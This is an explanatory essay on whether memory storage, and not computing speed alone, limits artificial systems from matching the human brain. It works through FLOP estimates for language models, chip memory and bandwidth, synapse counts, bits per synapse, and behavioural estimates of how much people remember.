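# Storage and compute as limits on matching the human brain's capacity with artificial systems

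## Storage, compute and what makes one of them the limit

Forecasters of artificial intelligence have long used the human brain as a yardstick. They usually estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does, then ask when computers that fast will be affordable. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil published well-known forecasts of this kind. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the evidence for such estimates in detail and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would suffice, given the right software. But a brain also has to store what it has learned, so hardware that matches it needs enough storage as well as enough speed, and the storage may be harder to provide.

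Storing what a brain holds may take many more chips than matching its computing speed. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). That is almost exactly Carlsmith's figure for a brain. (NVIDIA's published specification is twice as high, but the chip reaches that speed only on networks with a regular pattern of zeros.) The H100's memory holds 80 gigabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, on a common estimate, and at one byte each they would fill 100,000 gigabytes. One H100 would therefore be enough for the arithmetic, but the storage would take 1,250. The estimates of the brain's speed and storage are both rough, and one byte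 per synapse is little more than a placeholder. The gap would still be large if either estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, but it would close if a brain needed 10¹⁸ operations per second, which Carlsmith does not rule out.

### Bits, synapses and parameters

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible cases, so *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ cases. Eight bits make a byte, which has 256 possible values. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, a terabyte is a trillion bytes, and a petabyte is a thousand terabytes.

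Neurons (nerve cells) in the brain send brief electrical pulses, and synapses pass the signals from one neuron to the next. The stronger the synapse, the closer an arriving pulse brings the receiving neuron to sending a pulse of its own. Learning changes these strengths, and most neuroscientists think they hold much of long-term memory. An artificial neural network is loosely similar. It multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, then adds up the products and passes the sums to another layer, which does the same. People therefore often compare parameters with synapses. By that comparison, a brain-sized model would have about 100 trillion parameters, though one parameter may not be equivalent to one synapse.

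A language model is a network of this sort that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words from web pages into 22.9 billion tokens for training, which is about 0.7 words per token.

Training starts from random parameters. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It stores this fact in the values of many parameters, which also encode other facts, rather than as an entry in a table, and retrieving it requires running the model.

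SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, is a convenient example because its developers published its size, data and cost. It has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) describe the long first phase of training as when a model learns the structure of language and stores factual knowledge. They add that the choice of text matters more for a small model, because its limited capacity has to go to core knowledge and basic abilities, leaving little room for incidental facts.

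### Two rules for counting operations

Engineers measure a model's computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for computer code, explains that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. Running a model therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes.

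Training costs three times as much per token. After the forward pass, which produces the prediction, comes a backward pass, which works out how the error would have changed with each parameter. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the cost layer by layer. Each layer needs two calculations, both as large as its forward one: the first gives the effect of the layer's parameters on the error, and the second gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. That makes 2 FLOP forward and 4 backward. With *N* for the parameters and *D* for the number of training tokens, the total is

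training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

For SmolLM2, the first rule gives 2 × 1.7 billion = 3.4 billion FLOP per token, and the second gives 6 × 1.7 × 10⁹ × 11 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Ben Allal and colleagues report around 10²³ FLOP and about $250,000 of computing. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a paper on another small model, lists 1.13 × 10²³ FLOP for SmolLM2. The dollar figure is a rougher check on the rule. If the H100s that trained SmolLM2 ran at 40% of their peak speed, an ordinary planning assumption, 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 79,000 chip-hours, and $250,000 would be a little over $3 per chip-hour.

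Both rules leave out the computation a model does in the attention step, when it compares each token with the earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues wrote it as a second term and then dropped it because it was small for the models and 1,024-token texts they studied. But *How To Scale Your Model* finds that, in a typical model whose layers are 8,000 numbers wide, attention takes as much computation as everything else once the text reaches about 64,000 tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, keeps the factor of six and adds a term for the length of the text.

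More importantly, *N* in the two rules should count only a model's active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains separate blocks, the "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Counting active parameters predates the current popularity of such models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, has a column for the fraction of parameters active for each token. It lists one half for T5, which used one part of its network to read and another to write. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to Trinity Large, Arcee AI's mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active.

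| | SmolLM2 | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.7 billion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters | 1.7 billion | 13 billion |
| Size at 2 bytes per parameter | 3.4 GB | 800 GB |
| FLOP per token when running | 3.4 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Training tokens | 11 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Trinity Large has about 235 times as many parameters as SmolLM2 but does less than eight times the arithmetic for each token. A designer can therefore add a lot of storage to a model without adding much computation, so anyone comparing a model with the brain has to say whether they are counting all its parameters or only those used for each token.

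### Capacity, contents, fast memory and bandwidth

"Memory" can refer to several quantities that are easily confused. A system's storage capacity is the most information, in bits, that it could hold. SmolLM2's parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold at most 27 billion bits, or 3.4 gigabytes. Stored information is the amount a system actually holds, measured after compression, and it cannot exceed the capacity. A one-gigabyte file that repeats a single letter takes up eight billion bits but contains almost no information, because a one-line instruction could reproduce it. Likewise, an untrained model has its full storage capacity but contains no information about the world.

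A system can store much less information than it takes in. SmolLM2 went through its training text about twice, so it saw roughly 5.5 trillion different tokens. Its capacity works out to one bit for every 200 of those tokens, so it cannot hold a copy of the text, or anything close to one. People likewise take in far more through their eyes and ears than they can later recall.

Where the bytes are stored also matters, because a chip can compute only with numbers that reach its arithmetic units, and it reads a model's parameters from the fast memory attached to it. Disks hold bytes far more cheaply but deliver them far more slowly, so a computer can have ample storage and still have too little fast memory to run a large model. Developers usually give a model's size in parameters. EleutherAI, a research group, points out in a guide to these calculations that this figure must be converted to bytes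 to determine what hardware can hold the model. SmolLM2 fills about 4% of an H100's fast memory. Trinity Large would fill the fast memory of ten H100s, leaving no room for the computation itself.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its fast memory. The H100's is 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading its full 80 gigabytes once takes about 24 milliseconds. The brain has no obvious counterpart. As Adam Marblestone, a technical advisor to the foundation that published the report, told Carlsmith, the brain keeps long-term memory and computing in the same place, whereas a chip has to move every parameter from its memory to its processing units.

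### Binding constraints

When a task depends on several resources, usually only one of them limits performance at a given moment. That resource is the binding constraint, and adding more of it would raise performance while adding more of the others would not. On a chip, the binding constraint can be operations per second, bytes read per second or bytes held. If the chip can read and do arithmetic at the same time, How To Scale Your Model takes the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time as the best estimate of how long a computation lasts.

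When SmolLM2 runs on one H100 for one person, memory bandwidth limits how fast it produces text. Each token requires 3.4 billion FLOP, which takes the chip 3.4 microseconds. The chip also has to read 3.4 gigabytes of parameters, which takes about a millisecond, 300 times as long. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would nearly double the speed of the text, while faster arithmetic units would make no noticeable difference.

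If 1,000 people use the model at once, the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all 1,000 conversations. The reading still takes about a millisecond, but the arithmetic now takes 3.4 milliseconds and becomes the limit. On an H100, this happens above about 300 simultaneous tokens. In practice the gain from sharing each read is smaller because, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains, the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. Trinity Large does not fit on the same chip at all, because it takes up 800 gigabytes and the chip holds 80. Capacity is the limit in that case, even though the arithmetic for a token would take the chip less than 30 microseconds.

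More of one resource can sometimes make up for a shortage of another. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, did not have enough memory to store its synaptic weights, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He instead had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This let him run the simulation but took extra computation, and a count of the FLOP alone would not have shown that a lack of memory was the reason.

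In his estimates, Carlsmith deliberately assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, and he warns that the estimates alone do not show which computers could match a person. They also concern running a system, and the limiting constraint there may differ from the one in training or in learning during use.

Training a model takes far more arithmetic than using it once. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. By the two rules above, training a language model takes as much arithmetic as running it on three times its training tokens, or 33 trillion tokens for SmolLM2. Bandwidth limits training less often, because training processes many tokens together (about 4 million at a time for Meta's LLaMA 3-70B) and so does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the parameters.

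Training also needs more memory. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* notes in a worked example that fast memory has to hold the optimizer state, the training algorithm's running record for each parameter, as well as the parameters themselves. Fast memory also has to hold intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. *How To Scale Your Model* puts these results at 84 terabytes for a 64-layer model of width 8,192 that takes in 4 million tokens at once, if the chips keep them all. Engineers usually keep only some and recompute the rest, using more compute to save memory, as Izhikevich did.

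Training also depends on data. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's errors fall smoothly as parameters, data or compute increase, as long as neither of the other two is the limit. If the parameters grow and the data do not, the gains shrink. In their fits, a model eight times as large needed about five times the data to avoid this. Without enough data, part of the extra storage capacity would go unused.

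People keep learning as they work, whereas a language model's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. The model keeps what it takes in afterwards as a record of the current text, with a set of numbers for every token at every layer. In the simplest design, with 64 layers of width 8,192 and one byte per number, this record takes about a megabyte per token, so a long article of 8,192 tokens fills more than 8 gigabytes of fast memory. By comparison, everything SmolLM2 retains from 11 trillion tokens fits into 3.4 gigabytes. Designers can shrink the record. The alternative is to write new knowledge into the parameters, but that again requires the backward pass and the optimizer state, and the hardware may have room only to run the model.

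## The brain's capacity counted from its synapses

Most published estimates of the brain's memory assume one byte per synapse. *Information storage in the brain*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives 10 to 100 terabytes as the common view among computational neuroscientists. It takes that range from a 2012 article by Forrest Wickman, who got the upper end by assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection. AI Impacts cautions that a synapse may hold more or less than a byte, that some synapses may store nothing, that synapses may not be independent of one another, and that the brain may also keep information elsewhere.

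A more careful estimate of the brain's storage capacity multiplies a measured number of synapses by a measured number of bits per synapse. Each number could be several times too high or too low.

### How many synapses there are

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting them in small samples and scaling up. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports such a count for the neocortex, the folded outer part that makes up most of the human brain. The researchers randomly chose one hemisphere from each of five young men's brains after autopsy. They estimated the volume of the neocortex's four main regions by laying a grid over slices and counting the points that fell on neocortex. They then counted the synapses in small blocks under an electron microscope to get the number per unit of volume.

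Multiplying density by volume gave an average of 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of 17% across the brains. Because autopsy tissue deteriorates before it reaches the laboratory, the researchers also kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days under similar conditions. Their synapse density fell by 3.9%, which could have been due to chance. A later summary, *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), gives about 150 trillion synapses.

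The neocortex has roughly 20 billion neurons, so 150 trillion synapses works out to about 7,500 per neuron. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes a 2005 article by Drachman that gives 7,000. Estimates of the total vary, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* cites one textbook that gives 60 trillion for the cerebral cortex and another that gives 240 trillion.

There seems to be no convincing count of synapses outside the neocortex, so AI Impacts extrapolates. The neocortex has about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy. The whole brain would have about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if they are spread in proportion to volume, or 2.3 times as many if they are spread in proportion to energy use. From a count of 140 trillion in the neocortex, AI Impacts estimates 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain. The popular figure of 100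 trillion is lower than the best counts for the neocortex alone. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, attributes that figure to a standard neuroscience textbook by Kandel and colleagues.

One often-repeated estimate near 1,000 trillion synapses is for a three-year-old child, whose synapses later decline in number. Other estimates of about that size mistakenly apply the neocortex's average of 7,000 synapses per neuron to the whole brain. AI Impacts quotes an old Wikipedia article that did this with 100 billion neurons, for a total of 700 trillion synapses. But most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to control movement, and a granule cell has only a handful of synapses. One count in Nowinski's survey puts 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum. At 7,000 synapses each they would have 480 trillion,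 while at five each they would have about a third of a trillion. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) repeats the mistake when it multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses per neuron and 4.7 bits per synapse to get 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 350 terabytes.

Still, there is some evidence for the high figures. Nowinski cites a study of human cortex that found an average of 29,642 synapses per neuron, though it examined only 158 neurons. Multiplied by 20 billion neurons, that average would give nearly 600 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone. The calculations below use 150 trillion as the main figure, because it comes from a direct count, and 1,000 trillion as a high case.

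### How finely a brain can set a synapse

The more strengths a synapse can take, the more bits it can hold, but two strengths count as different only if the gap between them is larger than the random variation in each. Researchers can measure that variation by comparing two synapses that have had exactly the same history. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, realised that brains already contain such pairs.

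A neuron sends pulses along a fibre called the axon and receives them on branches called dendrites. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs on a dendrite, and the larger the spine's head, the stronger the synapse tends to be. Sometimes one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both get the same pulses and belong to the same receiving neuron, so if experience sets their strengths precisely, their spine heads should be the same size.

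Bartol and colleagues looked for these pairs in a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat brain from area CA1 of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories of facts and events. They reconstructed the block in three dimensions from electron microscope images and identified 449 synapses, 287 of them on spines that lay wholly inside it. They found ten usable pairs in this block and seven more in tissue from two other rats. All three rats were adult males.

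The paired spines were nearly identical in volume. The median coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a pair's two volumes divided by their mean, was 0.083. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites had a coefficient of 0.39 and matched no better than spines picked at random. The researchers calculated that 17 random pairs would match as well as the real ones only once in 5,000 tries.

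The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To turn this range into a number of distinguishable sizes, Bartol and colleagues borrowed a threshold from experiments on perception, under which two sizes count as distinct if an ideal observer can tell them apart 69% of the time. With a coefficient of variation of 0.083, each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one below it. The number of such steps in a 60-fold range is

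log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26,

and log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold makes little difference.

The observer's frequent errors reduce the information that can be recovered by measuring one spine. If the variation is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and synapses use the whole range evenly, the standard formula for a noisy signal gives about 3.6 bits. Bartol and colleagues, however, regard 4.7 bits as a lower bound, because errors in their measurements may have made the pairs look less alike than they were.

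The precision is surprising because synapses are unreliable. Many pulses arriving at a synapse release no neurotransmitter, the chemical that passes the signal on. If *p* is the chance of a release, reducing the noise to a given coefficient of variation (CV) by averaging takes (1 − *p*) / (*p* × CV²) pulses. For *p* = 0.1 that is about 1,300 pulses, or 22 minutes at one per second, and for *p* = 0.5 it is 145 pulses, or just over two minutes. Bartol and colleagues suggest that slow chemical reactions inside the spine do the averaging. The same noise would affect reading the strength back, so a single pulse cannot convey all 4.7 bits.

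Several of the same researchers improved the method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They went back to the original block, this time using only its ten pairs and 288 spine heads. They sorted the spines by size and started a new group whenever the next spine differed from the smallest one in the current group by more than the two spines in a typical pair differed from each other. This gave 24 groups, with a standard error of 5.4.

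If all 24 size categories were equally common, learning which one a synapse belonged to would provide log₂(24) = 4.59 bits of information. The fullest category had 36 spines, three times its even share. Allowing for this unevenness reduces the information to 4.1 bits, about the same as 17 equally common categories would provide. The published range of 4.1 to 4.6 bits comes from these two figures. It measures the information gained by learning which category a synapse is in. Salk Institute's press release *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) wrongly assigns that amount to each of the 24 categories.

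The older method assumed that sizes fill the range without gaps, which made it sensitive to extreme values. When Samavat and colleagues added one very large spine from an earlier study, the older method's count rose to 39 sizes, while the new method's went from 24 to 25.

Samavat and colleagues found a coefficient of variation of 0.12 rather than 0.083. This may be partly because they divide by *N* − 1 when calculating the standard deviation, which for pairs gives a result 1.41 times as large as dividing by *N* (0.083 × 1.41 = 0.117). The 2024 result is a better analysis of the 2015 data but not an independent replication.

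### From a rat's hippocampus to a human brain

Applying these figures to a whole human brain assumes that human synapses, in every brain region, are as precise as those in a small sample of rat hippocampus. It also assumes that each synapse stores something different. The pairs are an exception, since two synapses that always match hold no more information than one. The Salk Institute's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), the press release on the original study, puts such duplication at about 10% in the hippocampus.

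Precision varies even within the rat hippocampus. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) describes differences between regions and after long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that follows intense stimulation.

The most serious doubt comes from the mouse neocortex, because the human synapse counts mainly cover neocortex. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* mapped connections between neurons of one type in the visual cortex. Synapse size fitted a model with two parts, one that takes either of two values and one that varies continuously. When two synapses joined the same pair of neurons, their two-valued parts were closely correlated but their continuous parts were not. By the reasoning of Bartol and colleagues, the synapses' shared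 history would then determine only about one bit of each synapse's size, and the rest could be random drift. The finding covers one cell type in one area, but if it held throughout the human neocortex, the capacity would be about a fifth of what the hippocampal figure implies.

In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, Karbowski and Urban (2023) collected spine sizes from many mammals, including thousands of human spine volumes. The human spines came from the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of each hemisphere, of two people aged 40 and 85. Karbowski and Urban asked a different question, how much information the spread of sizes could carry, and found averages of 2 to 3 bits per spine for volume and surface area across the mammals. For rat hippocampus, their method gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits, while Samavat and colleagues found more than 4.

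The gap reflects how each group decided which sizes count as different. Karbowski and Urban had no pairs of synapses that shared both an axon and a dendrite, so they derived the smallest meaningful difference from expected fluctuations in actin, the protein that gives a spine its shape. Changing that assumption by half can shift the result by up to 40%. Measuring the human brain's precision directly would require such pairs from human tissue.

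### Terabytes or petabytes

For the neocortex, 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each come to 7.05 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 88 terabytes. This is close to the old estimate of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each. Other combinations of synapse count and bits per synapse give anything from 19 terabytes to more than half a petabyte.

| Basis for the bits | Bits per synapse | Synapses | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
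| Two-valued part of size, mouse cortex | 1 | 150 trillion | 19 TB |
| Karbowski and Urban, several mammals | 2 to 3 | 150 trillion | 38 to 56 TB |
| Samavat and colleagues, rat hippocampus | 4.1 to 4.6 | 150 trillion | 77 to 86 TB |
| Bartol and colleagues, rat hippocampus | 4.7 | 150 trillion | 88 TB |
| Same, upper whole-brain count from AI Impacts | 4.7 | 320 trillion | 188 TB |
| Same, high case | 4.7 | 1,000 trillion | 588 TB |

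Even the high case is below the claim that made the 2015 study famous. Terrence Sejnowski, a senior author, said in the Salk Institute's press release that the measurements raised conservative estimates of the brain's memory tenfold, to at least a petabyte. The release does not show how he calculated this. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte would require 1,700 trillion synapses, about 11 times the neocortex count.

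The tenfold increase also seems to come from counting sizes instead of bits. According to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, scientists had previously recognised three sizes of synapse (small, medium and large). Going from three sizes to 26 is roughly a ninefold increase, but the number of bits per synapse rises only threefold, from 1.6 to 4.7. Thomas Bartol, the study's lead author, told the magazine that a precise measurement for the whole brain was "still a long way off".

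An even larger figure, 2.5 petabytes, was already circulating. It comes from Reber and Smith's *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010), a magazine column in which Paul Reber, a psychologist at Northwestern University, answered a reader's question about memory. He started from about one billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or a trillion connections. He wrote that neurons combine so that each helps with many memories, "exponentially increasing" the capacity to around 2.5 petabytes, enough for three million hours of television.

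Reber gave no calculation for that last step, so his figure cannot be checked and should not be used as an estimate. His starting point is also too low, by a factor of more than 80 for neurons and 150 for synapses. His 2.5 petabytes would be 20,000 bits for each of a trillion connections, and still 133 bits for each of 150 trillion. Combining neurons does not produce an exponential gain in capacity. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of synapses, but capacity in bits is the logarithm of that number, so it grows only in proportion to the synapses. Reber himself cautioned that nobody knows how to measure the size of a memory.

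### Information in the wiring

The totals so far count only the strength of each synapse, but which neurons it connects is also information. Picking out one of the 20 billion neurons in the neocortex takes log₂(2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 34 bits, so the identity of a synapse's target neuron may seem to add 34 bits, seven times as much as its strength holds.

That overstates the amount, because a list of targets means the same thing in any order. A neuron with 7,500 targets could have them listed in 7,500 × 7,499 × … × 1 different orders, all describing the same wiring. Removing this redundancy saves about 11 bits per synapse. More exactly, the number of ways to choose *k* targets from *N* neurons gives about

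log₂(*N* / *k*) + 1.44 bits per synapse

when *k* is much smaller than *N*. With *N* = 2 × 10¹⁰ and *k* = 7,500, the result is about 23 bits. Over 150 trillion synapses this would be 430 terabytes, nearly five times the 88 terabytes for their strengths.

The formula also assumes that a neuron is equally likely to connect to any other in the neocortex, whereas most connections are local. *A Phenomenological Theory of Spatially Structured Local Synaptic Connectivity* derives the expected number of contacts between two neurons from their shapes and relative positions. Anything such a rule predicts about the connections adds no information. If, for illustration, a neuron's 7,500 targets were all among the million nearest neurons, identifying them would take about 8.5 bits per synapse, and the total would fall to 160 terabytes. Repeated contacts lower the total further, because the shared partner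 needs to be identified only once. Bartol and colleagues mention neurons in a deep layer of the cortex that make four to eight connections with the same partner.

Nowinski's much larger storage figures estimate the disk space needed for a complete map of the brain's synapses. His basic format uses 14 bytes per synapse to identify the two neurons and the points where they touch. For 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, he halves the number of synapses, reasoning that each belongs to two neurons, and gets 0.6 petabytes. With the highest published counts, he gets 29 petabytes. These are sizes of uncompressed files, so they are a poor measure of how much information the wiring contains.

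Some of the wiring also comes from genes and early development and has nothing to do with memory. Wiring can store what a person has learned only to the extent that experience decides which synapses form and survive. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats this rewiring as a form of learning in its own right. It sets the upper bound on the information a new synapse can store at the logarithm of the number of places where the synapse could grow, so a choice among 1,000 nearby targets would store at most 10 bits. The paper notes that an ideal observer who could inspect every synapse would reach this bound trivially. A brain has to retrieve the information through the firing of neurons, which is much harder.

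### How much of it a network can use

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner worked out a limit of this kind in 1988 for a very simple model of a neuron. The model neuron weights each input by the strength of its synapse and adds up the results, as an artificial neural network does, and it fires if the sum passes a threshold. It has to learn random associations, in which a coin toss decides whether it should fire for each random input pattern. Gardner showed that a neuron with many synapses can learn up to two such associations per synapse. Beyond that, almost certainly no set of synapse strengths produces all the correct responses.

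Each association is a yes-or-no answer, so the limit amounts to two bits per synapse. A neuron with 7,500 synapses could learn 15,000 answers, less than half of the roughly 35,000 bits its synapses could physically hold at 4.7 bits each. Finer control over the strengths would not let it learn more, because Gardner's limit already allows each strength to take any value. At two bits each, 150 trillion synapses would store 38 terabytes. A brain might store more than that, because real neurons are more complicated than the model and what they learn is rarely random.

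Similar limits apply to networks that recall a whole pattern from a part of it, as many researchers believe the hippocampus does. *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system* finds that the number of patterns such a network can retrieve is proportional to the number of modifiable synapses on each neuron, not to the number in the whole network. Halving the number of neurons used in each pattern roughly doubles the number of patterns the network can retrieve, but each pattern then contains less information.

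Gardner's limit assumes that someone can choose all the strengths at once to suit the whole list. A brain learns one thing after another, and new learning can damage older memories. Stefano Fusi and colleagues have studied how severe this damage becomes when synapses have only a few possible strengths. In a simple version, each synapse is either weak or strong, and every new memory resets a random 10% of them. After 22 further memories, only about a tenth of the synapses that stored the original have not been reset, and each new memory shrinks the remaining trace by another 10%.

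Adding synapses helps little. A memory trace's signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of synapses, but it decays exponentially as new memories are stored. Increasing the number of synapses a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, therefore only doubles how far back the network can remember, from about 22 memories to about 44. Resetting fewer synapses for each new memory makes memories last longer, but each one starts out fainter.

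Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed a way around this in 2005. In their model, a synapse still has only two strengths, but it also has hidden states that make it easier or harder to change. Synapses that change easily store new memories quickly, while those that resist change preserve old ones. Similarly, Karbowski and Urban note that small spines in real brains can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years. Some of the 24 or 26 sizes may therefore reflect how durable a memory is and add little to its content.

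However, synapses with few states do not necessarily have a small capacity. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated how many bits such synapses can store with the best possible learning rule. They store about as much as synapses whose strength can take any value, as long as the number of synapses per neuron stays below a certain limit. That limit is comparable to the numbers found in real brains.

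## How much people remember, and why their synapses could hold more

Synapse counts give the brain's storage capacity. Psychologists estimate how much a brain actually stores by testing what people remember of things they saw, heard or read. Published estimates of how much an adult stores range from about 0.1 to 100 gigabytes, while the synapses of the neocortex could hold around 88,000 gigabytes.

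### Two bits per second

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, made the best-known estimate. He tried several methods in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), and the results clustered around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, described the experiments for general readers. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later they took a test, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so even a faint memory could raise the score. In many experiments, a second group took the test without seeing the material. Landauer counted only the difference between the groups as memory, because a clever person can guess some answers.

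Suppose the first group gets 80% of the true-or-false questions right and the second group gets 50%. An answer that is right 80% of the time carries about 0.28 bits, compared with one bit for an answer that is always right, so a hundred such questions would show about 28 bits of memory. Dividing by study time gives a rate.

The rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person awake 16 hours a day for 70 years, or about 1.5 billion seconds, would store 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or 370 megabytes. Landauer's own figure is lower partly because he also allowed for forgetting. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

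Landauer also used picture-recognition experiments. He modelled memory as giving each picture a random code and calculated how long the codes would have to be to explain people's accuracy. For example, suppose someone has seen 1,000 pictures and wrongly "recognises" one new picture in ten. A new picture has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching any particular *n*-bit code, so 1,000 / 2ⁿ has to equal 0.1, and *n* is about 13. Landauer's results were 10 to 14 bits per item, according to *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), which adds that a later, larger picture experiment gave 13.8 bits.

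Thirteen bits are enough to tell a picture from several thousand others but far too few to redraw it. Landauer's figure leaves out any detail people remember beyond what the test requires, so it is closer to a minimum than a maximum. When a critic challenged the figure in 1988, Landauer titled his reply "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities".

### A language in a megabyte and a half

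Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much a person has to learn to know English. For each part of the language, they took the learner's uncertainty before learning and subtracted what was left afterwards.

| What an English speaker knows | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 |
| Sound sequences of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit | 12,000,000 |
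| How common each word is | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Grammar | the right structure for each of 111 varied sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. At two bits per second, that much would take about 1,700 hours to learn.

Word meanings make up 96% of the total, and nobody knows how to measure them. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in an abstract space, so learning a word means narrowing the whole space down to that region. Distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of word relations, suggested half a bit to two bits per dimension. The 300 dimensions came from earlier work by Landauer and a colleague. With 500 dimensions of two bits each, the total for English rises to 41 million bits. For a lower bound, they assumed that people are born with all 40,000 concepts and learn only which word goes with which concept. Specifying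 one of the 40,000 × 39,999 × … × 1 possible pairings takes about 554,000 bits, which brings the total down to 0.8 million.

Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate that people store two bits about how common each word is is probably one bit too high. It comes from an experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more frequent and were right 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that people answer incorrectly whenever both words fall into the same mental category, which gives four categories. But people who can't tell the words apart will still guess right half the time, so two categories fit the result better. The correction removes only 40,000 bits from the total.

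The estimate leaves out intonation, the conventions of conversation, the voices and accents of particular speakers, and which words tend to follow one another. It also covers only knowledge of the language, so the 12.5 million bits include what "Paris" refers to but not how to get around the city.

### Ten bits per second

A limit on how fast people take in information would also limit how much they can store. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements of human performance from most of a century and concluded that people work at about 10 bits per second. For example, an advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this rate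 covers only what changes the outcome of the task, such as which key the typist presses, and not small differences in how hard they press it.

Memory contests come closer to measuring storage. In one, competitors study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and then write them down. The record holder got 1,467 digits right, or 4.9 bits per second of study. In another, competitors memorise the order of a shuffled deck of cards and start recalling it five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so memorising one takes about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder did it in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorise about 12 bits per second while they inspect the cube.

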